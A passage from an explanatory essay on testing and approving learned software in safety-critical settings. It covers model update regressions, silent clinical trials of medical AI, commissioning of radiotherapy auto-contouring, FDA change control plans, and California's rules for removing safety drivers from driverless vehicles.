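|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 98,700 | 300 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 |

The update fixed 500 errors and added 300. Researchers call the 300 new errors "negative flips". They occur in 0.3 per cent of all scenes, a figure known as the negative flip rate. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides the flips by the new version's total errors, which gives 37.5 per cent. More than a third of the mistakes passengers will now experience are therefore ones the old version would not have made.

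The update has raised accuracy from 99.0 to 99.2 per cent, but it may have made the street more dangerous. If the 500 corrected errors were unnecessary stops for hedges and the 300 new ones are missed pedestrians, the town should reject the update.

A small replay could easily miss the problem. If the developers replay 100 randomly chosen scenes that the old version handled correctly, they have a 74 per cent chance of finding no flips. With 1,000 scenes the chance falls to 5 per cent, but they would typically find only about three flips. They might repair those three scenes without discovering what the three have in common with the other 297.

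Comparing the versions directly is more efficient than labelling all 100,000 scenes. The two versions disagree on every negative flip, so reviewers can find the flips by examining only the disagreements. In this example, those are the 800 scenes that only one version got right, plus any that the two got wrong in different ways. The comparison would not reveal mistakes that both versions share.

### How often updates break things

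Retraining can change which inputs a model gets wrong, even when the developers change nothing they consider important. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified 78.3 per cent of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of them. If the differences were evenly split, replacing one copy with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2 per cent of all the images without improving accuracy.

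D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the wider problem underspecification. Training is underspecified when many different models would score equally well on the test, so the score doesn't determine how the chosen one will behave in service. One version of the shuttle's program might recognise people by their legs, and another by their outline against the road. Both could pass a test in summer, but the first might fail when people wear long winter coats, and the second when they stand in front of hedges. A readiness criterion based on an average score can't distinguish between the two. The town would need separate criteria for coats, hedges and any other condition that matters, and would have to apply them again after every retraining.

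Yan and colleagues also tried to prevent flips. During training they added a penalty for each case,

(α + βc) × D,

where D measures how far the new version's output is from the old one's, and c is 1 if the old version got the case right and 0 if it got it wrong. The weights α (alpha) and β (beta) control how strongly the new version must imitate the old one in general, and how much more strongly where the old one was right. When they retrained a smaller network without the penalty, 6.44 per cent of all test images flipped from right to wrong. With their best version of the penalty, 2.35 per cent did, while the overall error rate was slightly higher, at 30.47 instead of 30.29 per cent. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced the flips further, to 1.70 per cent, but the combined model had about 16 times as many weights.

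Those experiments are six years old and concern image classifiers, but later work found flips in language models too. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports flip rates above 60 per cent for some updates and tasks, though some of its evidence comes from summaries scored on a continuous scale, where even a slight drop can count as a flip. It also reports more flips when the new model was only a little better than the old one, so small upgrades deserve at least as much suspicion as large ones.

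Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six pairs of successive open-weight language models released between 2023 and 2025. Every new model had a higher average accuracy than its predecessor. But on a set of 164 programming problems, each new model failed between 10 and 17 that its predecessor had solved, which was at least 8 per cent of the predecessor's correct solutions. When asked to name the loudest animal on Earth, an older version of Qwen correctly chose the blue whale, but the newer version chose the howler monkey.

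Testing the cases where the old model was unsure can help developers find flips, the correct answers that an update makes wrong, but its usefulness depends on the task. Sheng and Lu measured how often a randomly chosen flip had a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen case that stayed correct. Guessing would give 50 per cent. On one multiple-choice test the figure was 74 to 84 per cent in the five main updates, but on the programming problems it was between 44 and 64 per cent. Other warning signs did better on code, but none worked best across all tasks and updates.

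They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model. This clearly fixed more answers than it spoiled in only one of the three cases they describe. Their models are small by current standards, and they switched off step-by-step reasoning in the one model that had it, so the rates may not apply to the largest systems. The code tests are too small for fine comparisons.

More recent commercial models show the same behaviour, at rates that depend heavily on how people use them. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* reports a regression rate of 28.0 per cent when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini under one prompt, and 11.5 per cent under another. However, the second prompt led to more regressions for nearly all the model families in the study. A flip rate measured under one set of instructions is therefore a poor guide to the rate under another.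 *RAGFlip* (2026) applies the same kind of count to the search component of a question-answering system. Replacing that component can harm individual queries without any retraining.

An updated model may also still classify an image correctly but fail on altered copies that the old model handled. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes this loss of robustness. Replaying only the original images would not reveal it, so developers who worry about tampering or dirty lenses have to replay altered copies as well.

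### Repairs that come with a proof

Some researchers look for a change to the weights that provably corrects a given list of cases. For example, suppose the camera program reduces each image to two numbers, h for how much it resembles a person and f for how much foliage it contains. The shuttle brakes if h − af is above zero, where a is a weight that training set to 0.50.

The man in front of the hedge has h = 0.40 and f = 0.90. His score is −0.05, so the shuttle doesn't brake. Lowering a to 0.40 raises his score to 0.04, and the shuttle brakes as it should. But the same change raises the score of a nearby hedge with no one in front of it (h = 0.38, f = 0.90) from −0.07 to 0.02, so the shuttle now brakes for that hedge too.

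The engineers can require both cases to come out right. The case with the man comes out right only if a is below 0.444, and the case with the bare hedge only if a is above 0.422, so setting a to 0.43 provably fixes both. Each further case adds an inequality, and a computer can search for weights that satisfy them all or show that none exist. In a real network, the inequalities stay this simple only if the engineers confine the change to part of it, such as the final layer.

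The proof covers only the listed cases, so a third hedge could still cause trouble, and the engineers would have no more assurance about it than after ordinary retraining. Provable repair is therefore most useful when engineers can state exactly which cases matter. Work on the method has continued since 2021, and *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to unfair treatment by AI systems.

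Other repair methods come without such a guarantee, and their measured side effects vary. *DeepProv* (2025) reports repairs to a network that reads handwritten digits but fails on images that an attacker has altered. For one type of attack, the repair raised accuracy on altered images from 5.3 to 73.1 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 97.7 to 97.1 per cent. This is a good trade if attacks are likely. The fall is a net figure, so the repair introduced errors on at least six in every thousand ordinary images, and on more if it also corrected others. For another attack, a repair confined to one layer raised accuracy on altered images only from 13.1 to 36.3 per cent and cut accuracy on ordinary images to 87.5 per cent.

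### When the surroundings change

A learned component can start to fail without any update if its surroundings change. For example, residents may take up electric scooters, the council may repaint the crossings, or a new housing block may cast a shadow over a tram stop. The component's weights stay the same, but the images it receives no longer resemble its training data. Engineers call this drift or distributional shift.

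To an operator, drift looks like wear, because performance declines although nobody has touched the system. But replacing hardware doesn't fix it. Conventional code can go out of date too. A stored table of speed limits becomes wrong when the council changes the signs, but an engineer can see the assumed limits by reading the table. The camera program's assumptions are implicit in its training images, and perhaps nobody noticed that these contained no scooters.

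Monitoring the program's confidence can help but isn't enough, because the program may confidently classify a scooter rider as a slow pedestrian. The operator also needs people to label a fresh sample of recordings from time to time and compare the results with those from commissioning.

### What the standards require after a change

The main specification for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), from the International Organization for Standardization. It covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", which are wrong or inadequate outputs caused by the limits of an AI component. Hawkins explains that developers must deal with random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults" under ISO 26262, an older standard for vehicle electronics. The drafters therefore treated errors like the missed pedestrian as inadequately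 covered by the existing rules for coding errors.

ISO's final draft sets out what developers should do once vehicles are in service. They collect field data, evaluate the risk and choose countermeasures. If they retrain the AI component, they must revalidate it and get it reapproved before redeploying it. They must also re-evaluate the safety case periodically, which gives them a chance to catch drift even if nobody has changed the software.

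Hawkins also describes a requirement that developers report a component's known weaknesses, and the conditions in which they occur, to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. If a repair is only partial, for example if retraining fixes the hedge problem by day but not at dusk, that team can add a rule or restrict the hours of service.

Few companies seem to have made this routine. For *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 12 industry professionals and researchers about the specification, then asked six others to assess their proposals. They found that some individuals knew the specification, but companies largely lacked formal arrangements for meeting its 49 mandatory requirements. No law requires companies to follow it. They also point out that collecting new data, retraining and verifying again takes far more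 time and money than rewriting code, so a team under deadline has a reason to avoid it. Their sample was small and mostly Swedish and German, so it can't show how common the problem is worldwide.

The rules are still changing. ISO moved the specification to the revision stage in February 2026. For industry in general, the technical report adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards contains guidance but no binding requirements. According to the report, continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification because the behaviour gradually drifts from what engineers tested. Its planned successor will contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, lists the use of conventional technology to keep an AI system safe among them. Another part of the successor, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part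 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

Approval schemes may need their own change process. *In use monitoring of AVs Change Control*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, proposes feeding lessons from vehicles in service back into the scheme that approves them. If shuttles in several towns fail in front of hedges, the regulator could add hedges to the approval tests for every maker.

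### Differences of kind and of degree

Some of the faults found in learned software also occur in conventional software and hardware. Conventional programs have regressions, since a programmer who changes a shared function can break a feature elsewhere. Software teams ran regression tests long before they had learned components. Hardware can also have a design fault in every unit, like the shuttle's overheating door motor, and mechanics then have to replace each one by hand.

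Learned software has some advantages over hardware. Developers can replay the hedge failure as often as they like to test each candidate repair. The engineers who investigated Ottawa's first derailment had a broken bearing but could not rerun the accident. A software team can also send a repair to the whole fleet within days, though a bad repair would spread just as quickly, which is a reason to keep a hold point before release. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld note that many carmakers keep new software ready for release at all times but still require a person to approve its deployment.

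Coding errors and learned errors differ mostly in degree. Both affect the whole fleet, repairing either can cause regressions, and both kinds of software can go out of date. Learned components have more regressions, which are harder to predict and take more work to check for. The clearest difference in kind is between hardware and all software, because only hardware wears out.

Learned software differs from conventional software in two ways that are almost differences of kind. First, it lacks an independent statement of correct behaviour. An engineer can prove that a braking formula is right for every slope, but can only test a pedestrian detector on a sample of the ways a person might look in front of a hedge. Second, engineers can often show from the structure of conventional code that a change to the door program can't affect the brakes, but they usually can't find such boundaries inside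 a learned component. Neither difference is absolute, because badly organised conventional software can be nearly as tangled, and provable repair can guarantee a learned component's behaviour on a specified list of cases.

The kind of fault affects how much a team has to test after a repair. A team that corrects the hill formula can often argue that its earlier tests of the camera program remain valid. If it retrains the camera program to fix the error with the hedge, it also has to retest how the program handles cyclists, prams and crossings.

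## How is clinical AI tested before anyone acts on its output?

In a silent trial, a hospital tests a learned component on live patients but hides the output from staff, so the test doesn't affect anyone's care. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists other names for this method, including silent evaluation and shadow trial. It suits diagnosis better than driving, because other road users would have reacted to the software's decisions if it had been in control. Hiding a diagnosis from staff doesn't change the disease, and later tests often show whether the diagnosis was right.

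### How a silent trial works

The developers first lock the model, so that every result comes from the same version. The hospital then connects it to live records. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes how this was done at Stanford with 12 models that predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal. Such models might one day discourage doctors from ordering tests with predictable results. Whenever a doctor signed an order for one of the tests, the records system triggered the model. The software fetched the information already in the patient's record, such as diagnoses, medication and earlier results, and stored the prediction without showing it to doctors. Another program can later collect the laboratory's result and pair it with the prediction.

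Analysts then compare the predictions with the outcomes. If the model does worse than it did in development, the team looks for the cause and corrects it. The team should then run a second silent period on new patients, because a correction based on one group may help only that group. After that, clinicians begin to see the output, at first under supervision, so that somebody checks each prediction before acting on it.

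The usual measure of success is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Suppose a model scores kidneys for how likely they are to need surgery. If we pick at random one kidney that needed surgery and one that didn't, the AUC is the probability that the model gave the first a higher score. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

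All 12 Stanford models had a lower AUC on live patients than on old records. The drop ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium, where the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Corbin and colleagues, who trained the models on a research copy of the hospital's records, suggest three possible reasons. Patients or practices may have changed, some data in the research copy may not be available when a doctor orders a test, and the translation between the research and live databases was imperfect. Corbin and colleagues don't establish how much each contributed, but the models did better on patients with more data available. They recommend using the results of silent testing, where possible, to make the final decision on whether to use a model.

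A silent trial can also reveal that the developers studied the wrong patients. For example, they might have left out everyone who went home within a day, but nobody can tell who those patients will be when the model runs on admission. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends also measuring delays and the number of alerts. A warning that takes ten minutes to compute may arrive after the doctor has left the bedside, and a model that would raise 200 alerts a day on one ward is unusable however accurate it is. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends counting how often the model is run on patients of a kind it was not built for.

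### The infant kidney study

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that failed completely on live patients. It was meant for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The condition often resolves by itself, but some children need surgery. Doctors usually follow these children with ultrasound scans for several years, and sometimes with tests that involve catheters and radioactive tracers. The team, at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, wanted to predict from an early scan which kidneys were obstructed, meaning that the child would eventually need an operation.

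Researchers trained and tested a model on 1,643 kidney images from 294 patients, and it reached an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the images. From August to December 2020 they ran it silently, with a separate research team recording its predictions while clinicians treated the children as usual.

| Test | Kidney images | AUC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Other kidneys correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
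| Random fifth of the original images | About 330 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent period | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same images, with age and side of the body added | 523 | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same images, with the file format corrected as well | 523 | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent period, after retraining | 711 | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent period, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The confidence interval for its AUC ran from 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that it gave practically every image the same score. Random guessing on the 523 images would have given an interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.56.

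The team considered three explanations. The children in the silent trial were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, 42 per cent compared with 36. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment.

The team first gave the model the age and side for each kidney, which made almost no difference. They then found that the original images were JPEG files, which lose some fine detail to save space, while the new ones were PNG files, which keep every pixel. Preparing the PNG files the same way as before didn't help. When the team also saved the results as JPEG files and read them back in, the AUC rose to 0.85. A version without age and side reached 0.84, so nearly all the recovery came from the file format.

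Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model on the original images and those from the first silent period, and tested it on 711 new ones, where it had an AUC of 0.91. They describe the performance as robust across two independent silent datasets, but the first result, an AUC of 0.85, is not independent because it comes from the images they had used to find the correction. They report results on the new images only for the retrained model, so readers cannot tell how much the retraining contributed, or whether it made the model wrong about any kidneys it had previously got right.

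Even the 0.91 is hard to interpret without the underlying counts. Of the 711 images, 75 showed obstructed kidneys. The model flagged about 73 of those, but also about 290 of the other 636, so only about one flag in five was correct. That may be acceptable for a tool that helps doctors decide which children can safely skip invasive tests, since a missed obstruction does more harm than an unnecessary scan, but the flags would be a poor basis for scheduling operations.

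Kwong and colleagues also checked whether the model worked equally well for different groups. They report that the model detected 100 per cent of obstructed kidneys in girls, with a confidence interval of 100 to 100, but there were only six such images. By the reasoning of the zero-failure bound, a model that detects 61 per cent of obstructed kidneys in girls would have a 5 per cent chance of getting all six right.

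### Faults in the model, its inputs and its setting

The kidney study shows why a team should find the cause of a bad result before it retrains the model. In a model fault, the software receives the right data but gives a wrong answer because of what it learned. In an input fault, the data arrives late, incomplete or in the wrong form. The setting can also be at fault, for instance if a hospital uses the model on children older than those it was trained on.

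The repair depends on whether the fault lies in the model, the input or the setting. Retraining is the usual remedy for a model fault, though it can cause regressions. An input fault needs a repair to the data feed, and a problem with the setting may need only a different alert threshold or a narrower group of patients. If the Toronto team had responded to the AUC of 0.50 by retraining on PNG files alone, the new model might have failed on JPEG files instead.

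The model was also at fault in one sense. A doctor can read the same scan in either format, so a model that can't has learned to depend on something irrelevant to the kidney. Converting the files only hid this weakness, and the failure could return if the hospital changed the software that exports its images. A simple automatic check would catch it quickly, because a model that flags every child for surgery is obviously broken. But a feed that garbled one image in 50 would be much harder to spot, and after launch it would affect real decisions.

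### Setting up chest X-ray triage in Manchester

Silent running can also help a hospital decide how to configure a product it has already bought. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, worked with seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. The trusts planned to use commercial software to move suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. The software can detect 124 findings, such as a mass or fluid around the lung, but "cancer" isn't one of them, so each site has to choose in advance which findings should make an X-ray urgent.

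If a site chose too few findings, cancers would wait in the ordinary queue, but with too many, most of the queue would be marked urgent and the label would do little to prioritise patients. The team therefore needed to know how common each finding was among patients with cancer and among patients in general.

Researchers ran the software on old X-rays from 1,282 people with confirmed lung cancer. To represent patients in general, they also ran it silently on 13,802 consecutive X-rays requested by family doctors in June and July 2024. They then compared three sets of findings. One contained only findings at least five times as common in the cancer group as in the general group, another everything that the supplier and clinical leads had ranked as high priority, and the third was chosen by a panel of clinicians after looking at the data.

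| Set of findings | Number of findings | Cancer X-rays flagged | Ordinary referrals flagged | Urgent X-rays a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as common in cancer | 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% | About 25 |
| Clinicians' choice | 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% | About 50 |
| All high-priority findings | 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% | About 87 |

Bramley and colleagues assume that 1 per cent of the ordinary referrals, or 138 patients, had a cancer visible on the X-ray. On that assumption, moving from the shortest list to the clinicians' choice would catch about seven more cancers over the two months and make about 1,500 more X-rays urgent. Moving from the clinicians' choice to the longest list would catch only about two more cancers but add over 2,200 urgent X-rays. The clinicians' choice looks sensible, although the right balance depends on how many radiologists are available.

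The results also went into a safety case under DCB0160, the NHS standard for managing clinical risk when a hospital introduces health software. A table like this one is useful evidence because it lets the hospital predict how the queue will change before any patient's place in it changes.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. Bramley and colleagues chose the findings using the same patients on whom they then measured performance, which they call "calibration rather than independent validation". They also left out cancers that the original radiology report had missed, so the 95.9 per cent applies only to cancers where a radiologist had already noticed something. They estimate that 99.95 per cent of unflagged X-rays would show no cancer, but so would 99 per cent of all the X-rays, flagged or not. The paper's affiliations include the software's supplier and the company whose platform runs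 it, which is another reason to want a test elsewhere.

### What hidden output can't test

A silent trial can't show how clinicians respond to a prediction, because they never see one. Once the system is in use, they might ignore a correct warning after a week of false ones. They might also accept a wrong answer because the computer gave it, which researchers call automation bias. In Manchester, a radiologist who sees that the software has left an X-ray in the ordinary queue might look at it less carefully. The patients in that queue may also wait longer, and Bramley and colleagues say the effect on them needs further study.

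Outcomes can be misleading too. Suppose a hidden model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, but a nurse independently notices the same signs and calls a doctor, who treats the patient successfully. The record shows a false alarm, although the model was right. In the kidney study, the outcome was whether surgeons had operated, which Kwong and colleagues note can depend on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. A silent trial therefore partly measures whether the model agrees with current practice.

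To find out whether a model improves care, researchers have to show its output to clinicians and compare patient outcomes with and without it. Corbin and colleagues built their system so that it could display predictions for a random selection of patients, which allows a fair comparison with the rest. If a hospital won't randomise but its software raises alerts only above a certain risk score, analysts can compare patients just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, so a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert. This method provides little evidence about patients with much higher or lower scores.

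*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, covers 86 randomised trials, of which 81 per cent reported a positive main result. This is encouraging, but researchers are more likely to publish a trial that worked, so the figure isn't a reliable estimate of a hospital's own chance of success.

A model that changes care also changes the data analysts later use to judge it. If doctors used the Stanford models to cancel tests with predictable results, the laboratory would never produce those results. The remaining tests would be harder to predict, so the models would appear to have got worse. Corbin and colleagues warn that routinely updating a model on such data can do more harm than good. The silent period may be the last chance to measure the model's accuracy on patients whose care it hasn't affected.

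### No agreed pass mark

Silent trials don't yet have agreed, formal guidelines like those for commissioning a reactor. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a worldwide review of these trials led by Lana Tikhomirov, a doctoral researcher there. Her team found huge variation in how people run the trials and what they measure. Some trials used technical scores that weren't clinically useful, while others reported the bare minimum, without details of how the model performed in the clinic.

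None of the three studies above published a minimum performance figure, fixed in advance, that the tool had to meet to go ahead. The Toronto team set its alert threshold to catch 90 per cent of obstructed kidneys, the Stanford team compared AUCs, and the Manchester team weighed cancers against workload. An AUC of 0.50 is no better than chance, so it could be rejected without such a figure. But if the Toronto model had scored 0.80, the team would have had to decide whether that was good enough after seeing the result, much as Ottawa did with its railway.

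Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the kidney study and Tikhomirov's review, leads a project to write guidance and would like silent trials to become mandatory. The case for requiring them is strong because they put patients at little risk and can be cheap. Stanford's trial cost less than 300 dollars in cloud computing over five weeks, excluding the staff who built and ran the system. A requirement would achieve less without minimum standards, because a hospital could meet it by running the software for a month and filing the results.

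Evidence from later stages is also thin. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after the development stage and included only 18. They separated silent trials from studies of software in live use, and found the live studies were few, mostly from rich countries and weighted towards radiology. They searched only for peer-reviewed work in English, so they would have missed any monitoring that hospitals do but don't publish.

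### How radiotherapy departments commission AI

Radiotherapy departments were commissioning equipment long before they had AI. Before a patient receives radiation, staff outline the tumour and the nearby organs on each slice of a scan, and the treatment plan depends on those outlines. Software can now draw many of them. The American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO, 2026) counts about 70 AI devices in its field approved by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), most of them related to outlining.

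The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) calls for a team from several professions to commission the software on local data representative of the clinic's patients, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. In the United States, an American College of Radiology (ACR) technical standard requires a qualified medical physicist to carry out acceptance testing of treatment-planning systems and oversee their commissioning. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM, 2025) has guidance on independently validating "black box" systems whose makers also supply the test procedures. A physicist who relied entirely on those tests would be unlikely to find a fault that the maker had overlooked.

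Clinics usually test the software on past cases for which a clinician has already drawn outlines. *AI in Proton Therapy Treatment Planning* divides the tests into four types, which measure how closely the software's outlines match the clinician's, how much time the software saves, how clinicians rate the results, and how the outlines affect the radiation dose.

A common measure of the match is the Dice coefficient,

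2 × (volume inside both outlines) / (volume of the first + volume of the second).

If a doctor and the software each outline 100 millilitres of bladder and agree on 90 of them, the Dice coefficient is 0.90. Two outlines with the same score can differ greatly in risk. The tenth that the software missed might be a thin layer all round the organ, or a single lump beside the tumour, where the radiation dose would be high.

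Testing the dose addresses this problem. In *Clinical feasibility of Ethos auto-segmentation for adaptive whole-breast cancer treatment*, the software planned treatments from its own unedited outlines, and the researchers calculated how much radiation would have reached the areas that doctors had outlined. Their measures included the dose received by 98 per cent of each target. Two oncologists also rated the outlines. Of those drawn by the AI, 98.6 per cent needed minor changes or none. The worst results were for the boost, a small area that receives extra radiation, where 22.2 per cent of the outlines were unusable or needed major corrections. The software had copied the targets from an earlier scan without changing their shape, rather than drawing them with AI, so a clinic that tested only the AI's outlines would have missed the worst results.

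Clinics don't share a pass mark here either. *Evaluation of multiple-vendor AI autocontouring solutions* describes a clinic that compared three products and counted an outline as usable if doctors gave it an average score of 2.5 or less, where lower was better. Two products met this standard for 14 of 16 outlines, and the third met it for 10. Outlines that doctors had drawn and approved themselves met it for only 11, so requiring all 16 to pass would have ruled out the doctors' own work too.

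A sensible tolerance therefore depends on how much experts differ from one another. If two oncologists' outlines typically have a Dice coefficient of 0.85, requiring 0.95 from software makes little sense. *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of a commercial AI auto‐contouring tool* acknowledges that a test with only one doctor's outline for each patient can't measure this variation. At least two doctors would have to outline some of the same patients independently.

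The software still runs under supervision after commissioning, with staff checking its outlines slice by slice for every patient before using them. This check depends on staff paying attention. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* warns of automation bias and recommends human review of each case and regular tests on updated benchmark cases. It also suggests tracking how often staff correct the outlines, since a change can reveal a problem with the model or its users. Fewer corrections might mean that the software has improved or that tired staff have stopped looking for mistakes, and the benchmark cases help to distinguish between these explanations.

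### What a maker may change after approval

The Toronto team could retrain its model freely between silent periods because no patient's treatment depended on it. Once a company sells such a tool in the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review. Reviewing every retraining would be slow, and companies might leave known faults in place to avoid the paperwork.

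A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, and the FDA reviews the two together. The company may later make the changes described in the plan without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans.

In its guidance, the FDA asks the company to describe each planned change, set out how it will develop, test and release the change, and assess the benefits and risks, including how several changes might affect one another. The plan for developing and testing a change covers where new data will come from, how the company will retrain the model, and what results the new version must achieve.

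Suppose a company sold a version of the kidney tool. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new make of ultrasound machine. The plan might require the new version to detect at least 95 per cent of obstructed kidneys in a set of images kept out of training, with no loss of accuracy for either sex or any existing machine. If the new version detected only 93 per cent, the company couldn't release it under the plan. The company also couldn't use the plan to start selling the tool for adults, because that would change the device's intended use.

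In effect, the FDA applies its hold point to the plan for updates instead of to each update. The company must set its readiness criteria before it sees the results, which Ottawa's railway builders did not have to do. But the company does its own testing, so the protection depends on how demanding the criteria are. An update can raise average accuracy and still introduce dangerous errors, so a good plan would also require the company to compare the new version with the old one case by case and to use new test images from time to time.

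Plans of this kind don't require the software to retrain itself unattended. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) advises against unsupervised retraining in healthcare because it can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody has validated.

An update that passes the company's tests can still fail in a particular hospital, as the first Toronto model did when the files changed format. The hospital can guard against this by running the new version silently beside the old one for a few weeks and asking clinicians to review the patients for whom the two versions give different results.

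## When is the safety driver removed from a driverless vehicle?

Vehicle developers learn less from a silent trial than a hospital does, so at some point they have to let the software drive, with a safety driver at the wheel to limit the harm. Removing the safety driver is the most important hold point in the programme. California sets minimum test mileages and requires a safety case, but each company decides when its evidence is good enough to apply. Waymo has described in detail how it decides, but its description leaves out the pass marks.

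### What a safety driver proves and hides

Testing with a safety driver is good at exposing frequent faults on real streets, but the collision record reflects the software and the driver together, so it doesn't measure how safe the software is alone.

Suppose the software would cause a collision every 10,000 miles if left alone, and the safety driver prevents 99 out of 100. With the driver aboard, the vehicle would collide once every million miles and have a 95 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without a collision, compared with less than 1 per cent for the software alone. A clean record over that distance with a driver aboard is therefore very weak evidence that the driver can be removed.

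The log of takeovers is more informative, but engineers have to interpret it. In those 50,000 miles the driver would have prevented about five collisions, and probably took over many other times when no collision would have happened. A good safety driver brakes before the danger is certain, so the engineers can't observe whether a collision would have followed.

Developers use simulation to estimate what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. They remove the takeover from the recorded scene, let the software keep driving, and model how other road users would have responded. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) explain in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* that Waymo's predicted collision rate combines actual collisions with those found in these simulations.

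The predicted collision rate depends on how the simulated people behave. If safety drivers take over 20 times in 50,000 miles, and two of those takeovers would have ended in a collision according to the simulation, the predicted rate is one per 25,000 miles. If engineers then make the simulated pedestrians half a second slower to step back, and four of the takeovers now end in a collision, the predicted rate doubles. Nobody can check whether any single takeover prevented a collision. Developers can compare the predicted rate with the observed one, but only after they have decided to run some vehicles without a driver.

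Having a safety driver in the seat also doesn't guarantee that someone is ready to act. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had done too little to keep drivers from becoming complacent while monitoring the automation. Some months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each vehicle from two people to one. One crash can't show how common inattention is among safety drivers.

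Safety drivers find it hardest to stay attentive when the software is good. For example, if an early version makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, about once a shift, and the driver misses one mistake in 100, the vehicle crashes every 10,000 miles. If a later version makes such a mistake only every 10,000 miles, a driver who covers 100 miles a day waits 100 working days between them. If the driver now misses one in ten, the vehicle crashes every 100,000 miles. A 100-fold reduction in the software's mistakes has then reduced crashes only tenfold.

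Inattention also makes the log less reliable, because a driver who has stopped watching stops taking over, and the number of takeovers falls even if the software has not improved. This is one reason Zhao and colleagues rejected disengagement counts as evidence of safety. An eye-tracking camera, shorter shifts or a second person in the vehicle would make the log more reliable.

Some developers could fairly conclude that beyond a certain point a safety driver adds little protection and little information. That is a reason to doubt the value of further supervised miles, but developers still need separate evidence that the software is ready.

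### California's permits

California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Under rules the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026, manufacturers must obtain them in that order. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists minimums of 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, which the state had previously banned.

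A light vehicle needs at least 100,000 test miles before it can carry paying passengers without a driver. A heavy one needs a million, of which 200,000 must be in California, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. These minimums rule out only very bad vehicles, and a large company can meet them quickly. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 100 miles a day covers 100,000 miles in ten days.

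The safety case therefore has to supply most of the argument. It must address at least 14 areas the DMV has identified and cover the hardware, the software and how the company runs the service. DMV staff will assess its substance and may bring in outside technical experts. This differs greatly from the federal scheme, in which manufacturers may publish a voluntary safety self-assessment that the federal regulator neither approves nor comments on. Inside Global Tech notes that manufacturers have tended to fill those documents with general descriptions of their products.

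A permit also requires proof that the manufacturer can pay damages, through insurance or a bond. The vehicle needs a two-way voice link for emergencies and a visible sign that the automated system is driving. Staff must answer calls from police, firefighters and ambulance crews within 30 seconds. If local officials close off an area in an emergency, the manufacturer must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes. The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff.

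Before it grants a deployment permit, the DMV must give public notice and find that the company has tested enough to show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules don't define "unreasonable risk". A numerical limit would at least tell companies what they had to prove, although no ordinary test programme could prove that a system met a very low one. Without a limit, the DMV has the discretion to refuse a weak safety case, but applicants and the public have little to judge its decisions against.

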